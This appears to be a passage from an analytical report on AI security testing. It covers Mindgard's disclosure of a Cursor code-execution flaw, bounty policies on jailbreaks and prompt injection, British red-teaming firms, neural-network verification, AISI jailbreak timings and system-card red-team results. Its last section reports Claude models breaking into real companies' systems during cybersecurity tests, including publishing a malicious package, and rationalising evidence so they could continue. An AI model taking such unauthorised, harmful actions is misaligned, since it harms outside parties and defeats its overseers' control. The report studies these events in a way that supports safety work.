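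Nobody had publicly shown that Workspace Trust worked against this flaw either. Mindgard's first article included no test of it. Cyber Security News' *Critical Cursor 0-day Vulnerability Enables Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* reports that Trae, a similar editor that turns Workspace Trust on by default, still looked for Git inside an untrusted folder when tested.

Cursor was entitled to decide what its bounty pays for, but whether to protect customers is a separate question. In its first statement, the company mostly addressed whether to pay a researcher.

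#### Which versions, and was it fixed?

Mindgard wrote that the flaw was still present in the latest version it had tested. Its last dated test was on 30 April, 75 days before publication, using version 3.2.16, and Garraghan confirmed to The Hacker News that Mindgard had not tested anything newer. By then Cursor had reached version 3.11, but Mindgard's article gave the impression that Cursor was still unsafe on the day of publication. The article is also inconsistent about how many versions Cursor had released since the first report, giving "197+" in one place and "more than 70" in another.

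The CVE record lists only version 3.2.16 as affected, but Mindgard had found the flaw in an earlier version in December. Nobody had established the full range of affected versions.

Accounts of the fix also differ. Cyber Security News reports that Cursor told journalists it had addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes a spokesperson saying only "we are addressing this", which suggests the work was unfinished. Cursor's statement of 15 July did not mention a fix.

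The confusion affected at least one customer, whose security team stopped its staff from using Cursor. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a post on Cursor's forum, the customer asked for an official statement naming a version with the fix. The team's test suggested that a recent version no longer ran the planted program, even with Workspace Trust off.

In August, Cursor announced that its editor now locates Git itself and refuses any copy inside the open project, and it told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. By Cursor's account, this fixes the flaw that Mindgard reported. The customer's test makes an earlier fix plausible, but Cursor hasn't said which version first included the fix. The announcement covers only Git, and Cyber Security News describes separate research in which Cursor tried to run another planted program under different conditions.

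Mindgard handled the case fairly well. It found a serious flaw, waited seven months, and probably sped up the fix by publishing. But it should have installed the current version and repeated a very simple test before saying publicly that the flaw was unpatched.

### Mindgard's disclosure policy

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it once it is fixed or a deadline passes. This gives the vendor time to protect its users, and the deadline puts pressure on it to act.

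Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* contains two deadlines that seem to conflict. In an early passage, Mindgard commits to a 90-day deadline after its first attempts to contact the vendor, but in a later one it says it will publish 30 days after its first report.

Neither of two possible explanations for the shorter deadline fits the policy's text. The deadline might be for vendors that don't respond, since Mindgard asks vendors to acknowledge a report within 7 days and may move towards publication after at least three attempts at contact over 30 days or more. But the 30-day clause is not limited to those vendors. Alternatively, 30 days might be the normal period and 90 the usual maximum, since Mindgard may grant renewable extensions of up to 30 days, and two of these would bring the total to 90. But under the policy, extensions are exceptions to the 90-day deadline.

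Mindgard published the Antigravity flaw after 6 days, the Zed flaws after 31, the Cline flaws after 83 and the Cursor flaw after 211. Cline had not responded to repeated contact, according to Mindgard's account in Cyber Security News. Zed cooperated but got much less time, probably because it produced a fix quickly.

Mindgard's *Zed IDE Vulnerabilities & Coordinated Disclosure* praises Zed's developers for fixing related weaknesses beyond those Mindgard reported, and for letting Mindgard check the new version before release. *CVE-2025-68433*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, confirms that the new version requires users to trust a project first.

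The policy also lets Mindgard change the timetable "at our sole discretion" when a flaw has unusual features. That clause could cover all four cases, but a deadline that Mindgard can change whenever it likes isn't much use to the vendor. The policy is undated, so it may be newer than some of these cases. Mindgard could remove most of the confusion by stating when each deadline applies.

The section on AI is more carefully thought out. Mindgard accepts that a vendor may be unable to repair a model directly and have to add a guardrail, change the system prompt or restrict what data the model can reach. It judges these measures by how well they resist attack. If an attacker can get round a filter by rewording a prompt, Mindgard may refuse to treat the flaw as fixed. It will consider giving a vendor more time to retrain a model if the vendor protects users in the meantime.

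CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, anticipated much of this in an earlier report on disclosing flaws in machine learning. It warned that repairs are often slow, expensive and incomplete, and recommended telling users as well as vendors, since more of the protection would fall to users. This is a good reason for a researcher to publish a flaw that the vendor cannot fully repair, but a weaker one in a case like Cursor's, where a few lines of ordinary code could solve the problem.

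### Which reports vendors accept

Google and Cursor had channels for reporting flaws, but some AI companies do not. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that make AI products, drawn from lists by the research firm Gartner. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

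The three researchers, all at the University of Edinburgh, then recorded which kinds of AI flaw the policies explicitly accepted or excluded:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
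| False answers (hallucination) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Policies accepted jailbreaks in 3 of the 11 cases where they mentioned them (27%), and prompt injection in 10 of 14 (71%). Most of the 264 companies mentioned neither attack. With numbers this small, two more acceptances in place of exclusions would have raised the jailbreak figure to 45%, so the exact size of the difference between the two attacks means little. The difference is probably real, though, because the companies gave sensible reasons for it.

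Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. A prompt injection can harm someone else, for example when a shop's chatbot reveals a customer's address to an attacker. Most vendors would also find it easier to decide whether data had leaked than whether an answer was offensive.

These preferences help explain Mindgard's 85% acceptance rate. Mindgard reports memory errors and unsafe file loading, the kinds of flaw that vendors have accepted for decades. If it had sent the same vendors 156 jailbreaks, they would probably have accepted far fewer, however skilful the attacks were. The rate is good evidence that Mindgard's reports are accurate and well chosen, but it doesn't measure how well the company attacks language models.

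Money may also influence the choice. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. But the top reward for an AI flaw was never higher than the top reward for a conventional one.

### The product or the experts?

Customers buying Mindgard's software need to know whether the software or the company's researchers found these flaws, but Mindgard's descriptions differ. Mindgard credited its "technology" and "platform" in the August 2026 announcement, and credits its "research" on its website. In the Antigravity advisory, it credits "our team leveraging Mindgard technology" without explaining what the technology did.

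When a record names an individual, it is usually Aaron Portnoy, the former head of the Zero Day Initiative whom Mindgard hired in 2025. AVID credits him and Mindgard for one of the Zed flaws and also names him in its entry for the Cline flaw that leaked keys. He also wrote the articles on Antigravity and Cursor. The technical log in the Cursor article comes from a folder called "Audits" on what looks like his own computer, which fits an expert examining the program by hand.

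Mindgard's automated product works by sending prompts, so it could plausibly find the Cline flaws, in which hostile text makes an agent do something it shouldn't. It might contribute to a finding like the one in Antigravity by revealing the agent's hidden instructions, a step Mindgard considers key to its research. But it would have no obvious way to detect that a Windows program looks for Git in the wrong folder, or that NVIDIA's software mishandles a damaged model file.

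Mindgard may well use other software for that work. Its register averages nine or ten reports a month, which is a lot for a small research team, and by 2026 AI models had become good at finding flaws in source code. If it does, the results would be evidence for Mindgard's internal tools, not for the chatbot tests that customers buy. The company has not published how many of the 156 flaws came from each source. Judging by the 22 flaws here, expert staff probably deserve most of the credit.

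Customers may still benefit from the experts' work, which is added to the product's knowledge base. A new way of hiding instructions in a source file could become an automated test for every customer with a coding agent, but a memory error in NVIDIA's software is harder to turn into a test for the shop's refund chatbot.

### What happens inside customers' systems

The best evidence for Mindgard's product would come from its tests of customers' systems, but those results are private. Mindgard's disclosure policy excludes customer work, where disclosure follows the terms of each contract. This is reasonable, because a bank that has just learned how to trick its chatbot does not want anybody else to find out, and it might never hire a tester who published such findings.

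The public evidence is thin. The August 2026 announcement names no customer and gives no results. The most specific endorsement is from John Swanson, head of security at Zed, who confirmed in Mindgard's March 2026 announcement of its reconnaissance feature that the company's research had led to "actionable vulnerability submissions". His endorsement is valuable because he had to deal with the reports, but it concerns flaws that Mindgard's researchers sent him, not the experience of using its software.

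Mindgard's website also offers a report on continuous AI red-teaming by the analyst firm S&P Global. An analyst's opinion can help a buyer choose which products to try, but it shows how well the software works only if the analysts measured results on real systems. No published independent test appears to compare Mindgard's product with a rival, a free tool or a human tester on the same customer's system.

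Mindgard could publish useful figures without exposing any customer. It could report, across all its customers, how many flaws its software found in a typical system, how many the customers' staff confirmed, how many were serious, and how many were gone when the software repeated the test. It could also publish these figures for one unnamed company as a case study.

Until then, a buyer can ask to speak privately with an existing customer. The most useful questions would be which flaw the software found that the customer's own team had missed, and what the team changed as a result.

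## Other British university spin-outs that test AI systems

Few of the other British university spin-outs that test AI do the same work as Mindgard. Holistic AI and Safe Intelligence sell attack testing alongside other products, while Seclea and Aligned AI set out to sell something else.

| Company | University link | Launched | Does it sell red-teaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI | University College London | 2020 | Yes, as part of a governance platform |
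| Safe Intelligence | Imperial College London | 2021 | Yes, since 2026, alongside formal verification |
| Seclea | Royal Holloway, University of London | 2021 | No, governance software |
| Aligned AI | Oxford | 2022 | No, methods for aligning AI |
| Mindgard | Lancaster | 2022 | Yes, as its main product |

There may be others, since a young company can work for a handful of customers without much publicity.

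### Holistic AI: red-teaming as one part of governance

Emre Kazim and Adriano Koshiyama founded Holistic AI in 2020. According to Holistic AI's *OUR FOUNDATION*, they were researchers from different disciplines at University College London (UCL) who thought organisations lacked a form of governance suited to AI's speed and complexity. Kazim had worked on AI ethics in the computer science department. Unlike Mindgard, which grew out of research on attacking AI, the company therefore grew out of research on how organisations should manage it.

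Holistic AI's product reflects this origin. AI Magazine's *TOP 10* (2026) lists red-teaming as one of seven services, along with audits, risk management, help with regulation, an inventory of AI systems and a search for "shadow AI" (systems that staff use without approval). At the online shop, the software might start by finding that the marketing team has a second chatbot the security team doesn't know about. In a large company, this could be more useful than running many more attacks on the known chatbot.

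Holistic AI names more customers than Mindgard. Holistic AI's *Emre Kazim* lists Allegis, Mapfre, Michelin, Unilever, Wikimedia and Writer, and AI Magazine also found Siemens and Starling Bank on the company's website. These names are weak evidence about the red-teaming, because a customer might have bought the inventory and never run an attack.

In September 2025, Holistic AI (2025) announced that its joint entry with UCL had finished in the top ten of more than 600 in a competition to red-team gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. The entry won $50,000. It compared attacks on the model alone with attacks on an agent built around the model, using software called AgentSeer to break the agent's work into separate actions. This comparison is useful because a model that refuses a request in conversation may still act on it when the same text comes back from a tool. The prize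 was for a research project, so a customer would still have to find out how much of that work is in the product.

AI Magazine lists Holistic AI's headquarters as California, but the company has kept its link with UCL. In November 2025 the two planned a two-day event at UCL for 200 people to build and test agents. Holistic AI (2025) announced the event from London.

### Safe Intelligence: proofs about small changes

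Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of safe AI at Imperial College London, launched Safe Intelligence in 2021 to sell verification techniques from his department. He is now its chief technology officer, and Steven Willmott is chief executive. The company raised £4.15 million in 2025, less than a fifth of what Mindgard raised in August 2026. Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* mentions two intended uses: models that decide who gets a loan and systems that control autonomous cargo aircraft. The company was then offering its platform through an early user programme.

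Its original product uses formal verification rather than red-teaming. Formal verification of a neural network usually means proving that every input within a set distance of a given input produces the same output.

Suppose the online shop uses a tiny model to decide which customers can pay later. The model takes an income score *a* and a debt score *b*, calculates *y* = 2*a* − *b*, and approves the customer if *y* is positive. One customer has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 0.5, so *y* is 1.5. Both scores are estimates that could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, and the shop wants to know whether such errors could change the decision.

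The lowest possible *y* comes from the smallest *a* and the largest *b*, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. The highest comes from the largest *a* and the smallest *b*, which gives 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. These two sums show that *y* stays between 1.2 and 1.8 for all of the infinitely many combinations of errors. Its sign cannot change, so the customer is always approved.

A red team would instead try particular values of *a* and *b*. That would be enough for such a simple formula, but a real network can behave oddly in a small pocket of inputs. If the pocket made up one part in 100,000 of the region, 1,000 random samples would miss it about 99% of the time. Good attackers search more cleverly than this and often find such pockets, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

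The proof covers only one customer and errors of up to 0.1, so the next customer needs a new proof. It shows that the decision is stable but not that it is right, so it would be just as valid if the formula approved people who cannot repay.

### Why proofs get harder as networks grow

A neural network computes its output in many steps. A fast verifier calculates a range of possible values for each step and uses it to calculate the next range, but these ranges tend to become too wide.

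Suppose a second model calculates *u* = *a* − *b* and *v* = *a* + *b*, then adds them. The *b* terms cancel, so the total is 2*a*, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2 with the same errors as before. A verifier that handles one step at a time calculates a wider range. It bounds *u* between 0.3 and 0.7 and *v* between 1.3 and 1.7, then adds those bounds to get a total between 1.6 and 2.4. The lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest *u*, which needs *b* to be 0.6, with the lowest *v*, which needs *b* to be 0.4.

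If the shop approves customers who score more than 1.65, this customer is safe but the verifier cannot prove it. The verifier can halve the range of *b* and check each half separately. The lower limit then rises from 1.6 to 1.7 in both halves, which is enough. This method is called "branch and bound". It works well on small problems, but halving the ranges of 20 inputs produces more than a million combinations to check.

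A verifier can therefore end with a proof, with a counterexample (an input that does change the output), or with neither before time runs out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring of an annual competition that compares these tools. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The large penalty seems about right, since people rely on a proof in a way that they would not rely on a test. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines ranges of this general kind with branch and bound.

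### A runway classifier that moved ten centimetres

Safe Intelligence's most informative public result is a poor score for a neural network that predicts whether a runway is visible in a camera image. The prediction is meant to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. With Joby Aviation, an American aircraft company, Safe Intelligence's researchers examined whether moving the camera slightly could change the prediction.

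In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) worked out how each pixel changes as the camera moves, put upper and lower limits on every pixel, and passed these limits to a verifier. The verifier could certify only 16% of the test images against shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1% against rotations of 1 degree.

The classifier may correctly classify some of the 84% or 99% of images without a certificate every time, because the pixel limits admit pictures that no camera movement could produce. The method also assumes a flat scene with nothing blocking the view, and the network's developers had not trained it to withstand camera movement. Still, anyone who wants to put this model in a cockpit now knows that evidence of its stability is missing for nearly every image, which an ordinary accuracy score would not have shown.

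Durand and colleagues also tested networks from the competition. On handwritten digits, they could verify 76% of images against turns of up to 1 degree to the side, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10. On traffic signs, they could verify none of the images against any of the six kinds of camera movement, though 178 of those checks ran out of time. They suspected that the black borders around the shifted pictures might be the cause, but more realistic borders made no difference.

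Lomuscio's group has checked much larger networks by limiting how the image can change. A single number describes a rotation, however many pixels it moves, so there is far less to search than if every pixel could vary by itself. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) used this to assess large image classifiers, including vision transformers, in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*. The company reported reaching networks with 300 million parameters, according to a profile published with the conference talk *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* (Cichra, 2026). The method guarantees a correct answer only under certain conditions. Otherwise it could miss a failure, although Zhang and colleagues found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks.

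### Why nobody can yet prove a chatbot safe

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million parameters, the numbers set in training. A fairly small language model with 8 billion parameters is 58 times bigger. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, used networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

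A part of the transformer called attention adds to the difficulty. It gives each token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Raising one token's share lowers all the others, so a verifier cannot treat the tokens separately without losing precision.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast, exact way to handle this conversion when the verifier knows only a range for each score. In the worst case, every score is always at one end of its range. With 16 tokens that leaves 65,536 combinations, but sorting the tokens by their effect on the result cuts these to 17. On a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the share of correctly classified pictures with a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. On a model that recognises all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2% for the same amount of change to the pixels. The verifier's estimates for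 the rest of the network are still loose.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) showed that some of the difficulty is unavoidable. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which decides which tokens to read and what to take from them. Ataei proved that finding the worst case for a single head can be NP-hard even with only two tokens, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This hardness arises when the token doing the reading can change along with the tokens it reads. If the reading token stays fixed, or if the verifier only has to consider a list of possible substitutes for each token, the exact answer is easy to compute.

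Ataei also developed a better approximation and tried it on every head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its limits were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of standard tools. But he analysed each head separately, so the results do not guarantee what the whole model will write.

The remaining problem is defining what counts as a nearby input, which a faster computer would not solve. Words have no equivalent to making a pixel 1% brighter. Adding "not" to an email reverses its meaning, while a polite rewrite can change every word without changing the meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning. However, it predicts that researchers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

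Even then, the shop would have to state mathematically what it wants to prove, which is easy for "the output stays positive" but not for "the chatbot never grants a refund that a sensible manager would refuse".

Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that existing guarantees for large language models cover a filter around the model, a statistical sample of prompts or an agent's actions, but not everything the model itself could do. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead tries to put a rigorous limit on the probability of a rare failure. Such a limit could suit a shop that can tolerate a few bad refunds, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying and repeat whatever works.

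For the refund chatbot, proof is most useful outside the model. A programmer could prove that the payment code always enforces its fixed refund limit, but would still need attack tests for every decision the model can make below that limit.

### Safe Intelligence starts selling attack tests

Safe Intelligence has reached a similar conclusion about its own product. When it raised money in 2025, its lead investor, Amadeus Capital Partners, said that some of the company's techniques would also apply to language models "at a later stage". A year later the company launched Spec27, which tests AI agents by sending them inputs. Willmott wrote in *Spec27* that verification methods developed for images and tables "don't translate well" to language models, even for narrow uses, because the models and the range of possible inputs are huge and customers often have no access to the underlying model.

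A Spec27 customer first describes how its agent should behave, and the software generates tests from that description. The customer can choose from a growing list of adversarial methods that alter the inputs. The software also checks that each altered input stays close in meaning to the original. For example, if a shop specifies that its chatbot must ask for an order number before discussing a refund, Spec27 could try the same request in many wordings and look for one that gets the chatbot to discuss the refund without asking for the number.

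This overlaps heavily with automated red-teaming, although Safe Intelligence calls it validation. Spec27 starts from what the agent ought to do, so it should be good at catching ordinary failures that matter to the customer. Mindgard's tests are based on what attackers do, which should help it catch tricks the customer would never think to write a rule about.

Willmott described Spec27 as made in London, and it was free at launch. The company was founded on proofs but now offers sample-based testing for language models. This suggests that its researchers can't produce proofs for chatbots, since they know proof methods as well as anybody and would have had a strong commercial reason to sell them.

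### Seclea and Aligned AI

Students and academics in Royal Holloway's information security department launched Seclea in October 2021, guided by Konstantinos Markantonakis, a professor there. Like Mindgard, it went through the government's CyberASAP programme. Royal Holloway (2021) described Seclea's product as a platform that helps organisations put a responsible AI framework into practice, which makes it closer to Holistic AI's governance software than to an attack tool.

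Aligned AI launched in February 2022, three months before Mindgard. Its co-founder Stuart Armstrong had been a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, but he introduced the company simply as "an Oxford based startup", so its formal ties to the university may be looser than those of the others. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong said its purpose was applied research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He and his colleagues considered AI a threat to humanity's existence and hoped to supply solutions to the developers of powerful systems.

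According to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, the company's main idea was "value extrapolation", which roughly means that a system should carry its goals over sensibly from the situations it learned in to new ones. EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* lists ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI as methods that became products. A buyer would use such methods to change a model's behaviour, whereas a red team only reports its current behaviour. Aligned AI therefore belongs with AI safety research more than with Mindgard's competitors.

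Universities also support start-ups that do not come from their research, such as MantaRAI, a responsible-AI company at Edinburgh University's Bayes Centre. Its chief executive and chief technology officer have master's degrees in AI, from Edinburgh and King's College London, and were previously early employees of a climate software company.

### Larger companies are buying the testers

Several of Mindgard's closest foreign counterparts now belong to bigger companies, or have agreed to:

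| Company | Best known for | Buyer | Deal announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Testing models and filtering their inputs | Cisco | August 2024 |
| Protect AI | Scanning models for security flaws | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 |
| Lakera | A guardrail against prompt injection | Check Point | September 2025 |
| SPLX | Automated red-teaming | Zscaler | November 2025 |
| Promptfoo | Open-source testing of AI applications | OpenAI | March 2026 |

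Two of the five had academic roots like Mindgard's. A Harvard professor co-founded Robust Intelligence, and Lakera has roots at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. Of the 426 mergers and acquisitions SecurityWeek counted in 2025, only 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

Unlike the first four buyers, which sell computer security, OpenAI sells the models that Promptfoo tests. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, once the deal closed. It also promised to continue the open-source project. By OpenAI's count, more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used Promptfoo's tools. The companies did not disclose the price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

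### Does it matter who owns the tester?

A takeover can improve testing. Many companies would never buy a separate red-teaming product but may well run a test that comes with the platform they already use. A tester inside OpenAI could also study the model itself and ask its developers to retrain it, while an outsider can usually only suggest a new system prompt or a guardrail. OpenAI has good reason to want the flaws found, since a customer whose agent leaks data may blame the model.

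Ownership becomes a problem when test results could hurt the owner. Suppose the shop's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, and a test shows that a rival's model would grant half as many fraudulent refunds. An independent tester would readily report this. A tester that belongs to OpenAI might report it too, but its managers have little reason to spend money on making such comparisons easy. Rival developers may also hesitate to let it examine unreleased products. The owner can skew the testing without anyone falsifying a result, by deciding which tests to build next.

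Promptfoo's open-source code limits the danger, because outsiders can read the tests and continue the project if OpenAI neglects it. This protection does not extend to the private attacks and hosted services, which customers cannot inspect in the same way.

Security companies have a different conflict of interest. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Zscaler all sell protection, so a long list of flaws may help them sell a filter, and they might be less keen to publicise an attack that gets past their own. Mindgard has not been bought, but it also offers to defend its customers' AI systems, so it has a similar conflict. A small independent company can also be under pressure from a few large customers or from investors who want quick growth.

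How much a tester's ownership matters depends on what the test is for. If the shop wants to find and fix flaws in its own chatbot, it can check each reported flaw itself, so a tester owned by the model's supplier may do the job well. If it wants to choose between two suppliers, or to convince an insurer that the chatbot is safe, it should use a tester that neither supplier owns. The British government's Code of Practice recommends independent security testers, and a test by the model's developer would hardly meet the intent of that advice.

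Safe Intelligence has made independence part of its pitch. BetaList's *Spec27* says validation should be independent and should survive a change of model or vendor. Customers should also want it to survive a change in the tester's ownership. Safe Intelligence and Mindgard both have venture capital investors, who usually get their money back when a company is sold or lists its shares, so either could eventually have a larger owner. Customers can prepare by keeping copies of the attacks, the answers and the rules for judging them, and by making sure their contracts allow another tester to use them.

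## How enterprise testing relates to red-teaming done for safety

Companies hire Mindgard to protect their own businesses. Governments and AI developers often red-team models for safety instead, to find out whether a model could cause or help cause serious harm, whoever deploys it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation established in 2023, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems in this way by the end of 2025.

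| | Enterprise testing | Safety-motivated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company that deploys the system | Governments and AI developers |
| Testers' access | Usually the same as a customer's | Sometimes includes models without safeguards, internal records and staff |
| Assumed attacker | A fraudster, a rival or a mischievous user | Somebody who wants to do serious harm, or nobody, if the danger is the model's own behaviour |
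| What counts as failure | The system breaks the customer's rules | The model does serious harm or gives real help towards it |
| What the public sees | Selected flaws in well-known products | Summaries, usually without details of the attacks |
| Who can fix it | The customer, within its own application | The model's developer |

If somebody gets the shop's chatbot to write instructions for a weapon, the shop mainly fears that a screenshot will appear in the newspapers. It could restrict the chatbot to questions about orders, but that wouldn't change the underlying model, which thousands of other applications may use. A safety tester would ask whether the instructions were correct, whether they gave a would-be attacker new information, and whether the developer could stop the model from producing them. The tester would have little interest in fraudulent refunds, even though they could ruin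 the shop.

The two kinds of tester can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Mindgard's software tries to extract a target's system prompt, because an attacker could learn from it. Anthropic does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompts, and publishes them itself. Both positions make sense because some prompts are more sensitive than others. A shop's prompt, for example, may contain refund rules that would help a fraudster.

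Safety testers often get better access than enterprise testers, who normally see only the finished chatbot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that outside evaluators may test versions trained against harmful answers, versions without that training, or both. The difference between the versions shows what an attacker would gain by defeating the training.

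Both kinds of tester face commercial or political pressure. AI developers hire private companies for some of their safety tests, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. AISI also compares models' safeguards without naming the models, so buyers cannot use its figures to choose between suppliers.

### How long it takes to break a model's safeguards

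AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of malicious requests to the same model. They want the jailbroken model's answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

Jailbreaks were getting harder to find, at least for some models. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, a roughly forty-fold increase. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours "between model generations", which makes two measurements sound like a general trend. Part of the difference is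 the time it takes to invent an attack, because the expert broke the first system with a technique that was already public but needed a new one for the second.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and safeguards on other subjects can be much easier to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer may add a separate filter for one dangerous subject and rely on the model's general training for the rest. Davies also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

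In data from a public competition, AISI found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, so capability alone is a poor guide for buyers who want a secure model. The effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter more.

Hours of expert work are in some ways a better measure than an attack success rate, which depends heavily on the mix of attacks. They give a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take, but they depend on who the expert is and apply only to the first person to find a jailbreak. If that person posts it online, the next attacker may need only minutes.

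Later results are harder to compare. When AISI tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, its testers needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, according to SC Media. After about two days they had extended it to some multi-step tasks in which the model used tools, but they could not complete a long attack. AISI warned that these were interim results from a short test, and that the times did not measure how Fable's safeguards compared with those of other models.

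Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable in thousands of hours of testing by governments, private companies and its own staff. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a jailbreak can work on many questions about one subject without unlocking a wide range of harmful tasks.

Automation may also make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might need computing time more than expertise.

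### What the leading laboratories report

Developers publish many of their own safety tests in system cards, which are technical reports on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys a system. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to assess how much outsiders could verify. Outsiders can't do this for enterprise tests because the reports belong to the customers.

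For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic hired outside companies to attack the safeguards against hacking. Its system card gives these results:

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | 11 possible failures, but no complete attack using Fable alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
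| Gray Swan | Automated questions on 200 topics, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses | Useful answers on two topics, both with good and bad uses |

How many of the 11 possible failures count as failures depends on the definition. In one case, Anthropic judged that its policy allowed the answers. In the other ten, the testers had asked for pieces that were each acceptable, without revealing the purpose. Six of these led to no working attack, and in the other four the testers produced a working attack only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable, but the card describes no test of this.

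An enterprise test would probably miss those four cases because it examines one target at a time. A safety tester has to consider what a determined criminal could do by combining several models. The shop has less reason to care what somebody does elsewhere with an innocent-looking answer from its chatbot.

Some of the methods are nevertheless very similar. Anthropic also uses automated red-teaming, much like what Mindgard sells. Its automated attacker can send up to 400 messages to the target and go back to an earlier point when it gets stuck. The attacker has to achieve a concrete goal on an isolated computer, and a program checks whether it did, which is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of a chatbot's answer.

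OpenAI also reports that its models have improved. In its own tests of how the models handle hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also has filters outside the model, which still matter because the model failed to refuse 8.5% of requests and a persistent attacker can keep trying. OpenAI repeats old jailbreaks on each new model to check that they no longer work.

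### When Claude attacked real companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

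Anthropic first described the incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers tested the explanation by "resampling", which meant restarting a model from some point in the record, changing the evidence it saw and watching whether it acted differently.

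Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless in pursuing its task and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

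Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it was much less likely to proceed. Clearer instructions about permitted targets might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but probably not Mythos 5.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, eventually realised that it was on the real internet and immediately stopped attacking. In most reruns it carried on, so a tester who saw only the original run could have wrongly concluded that the model had good judgement.

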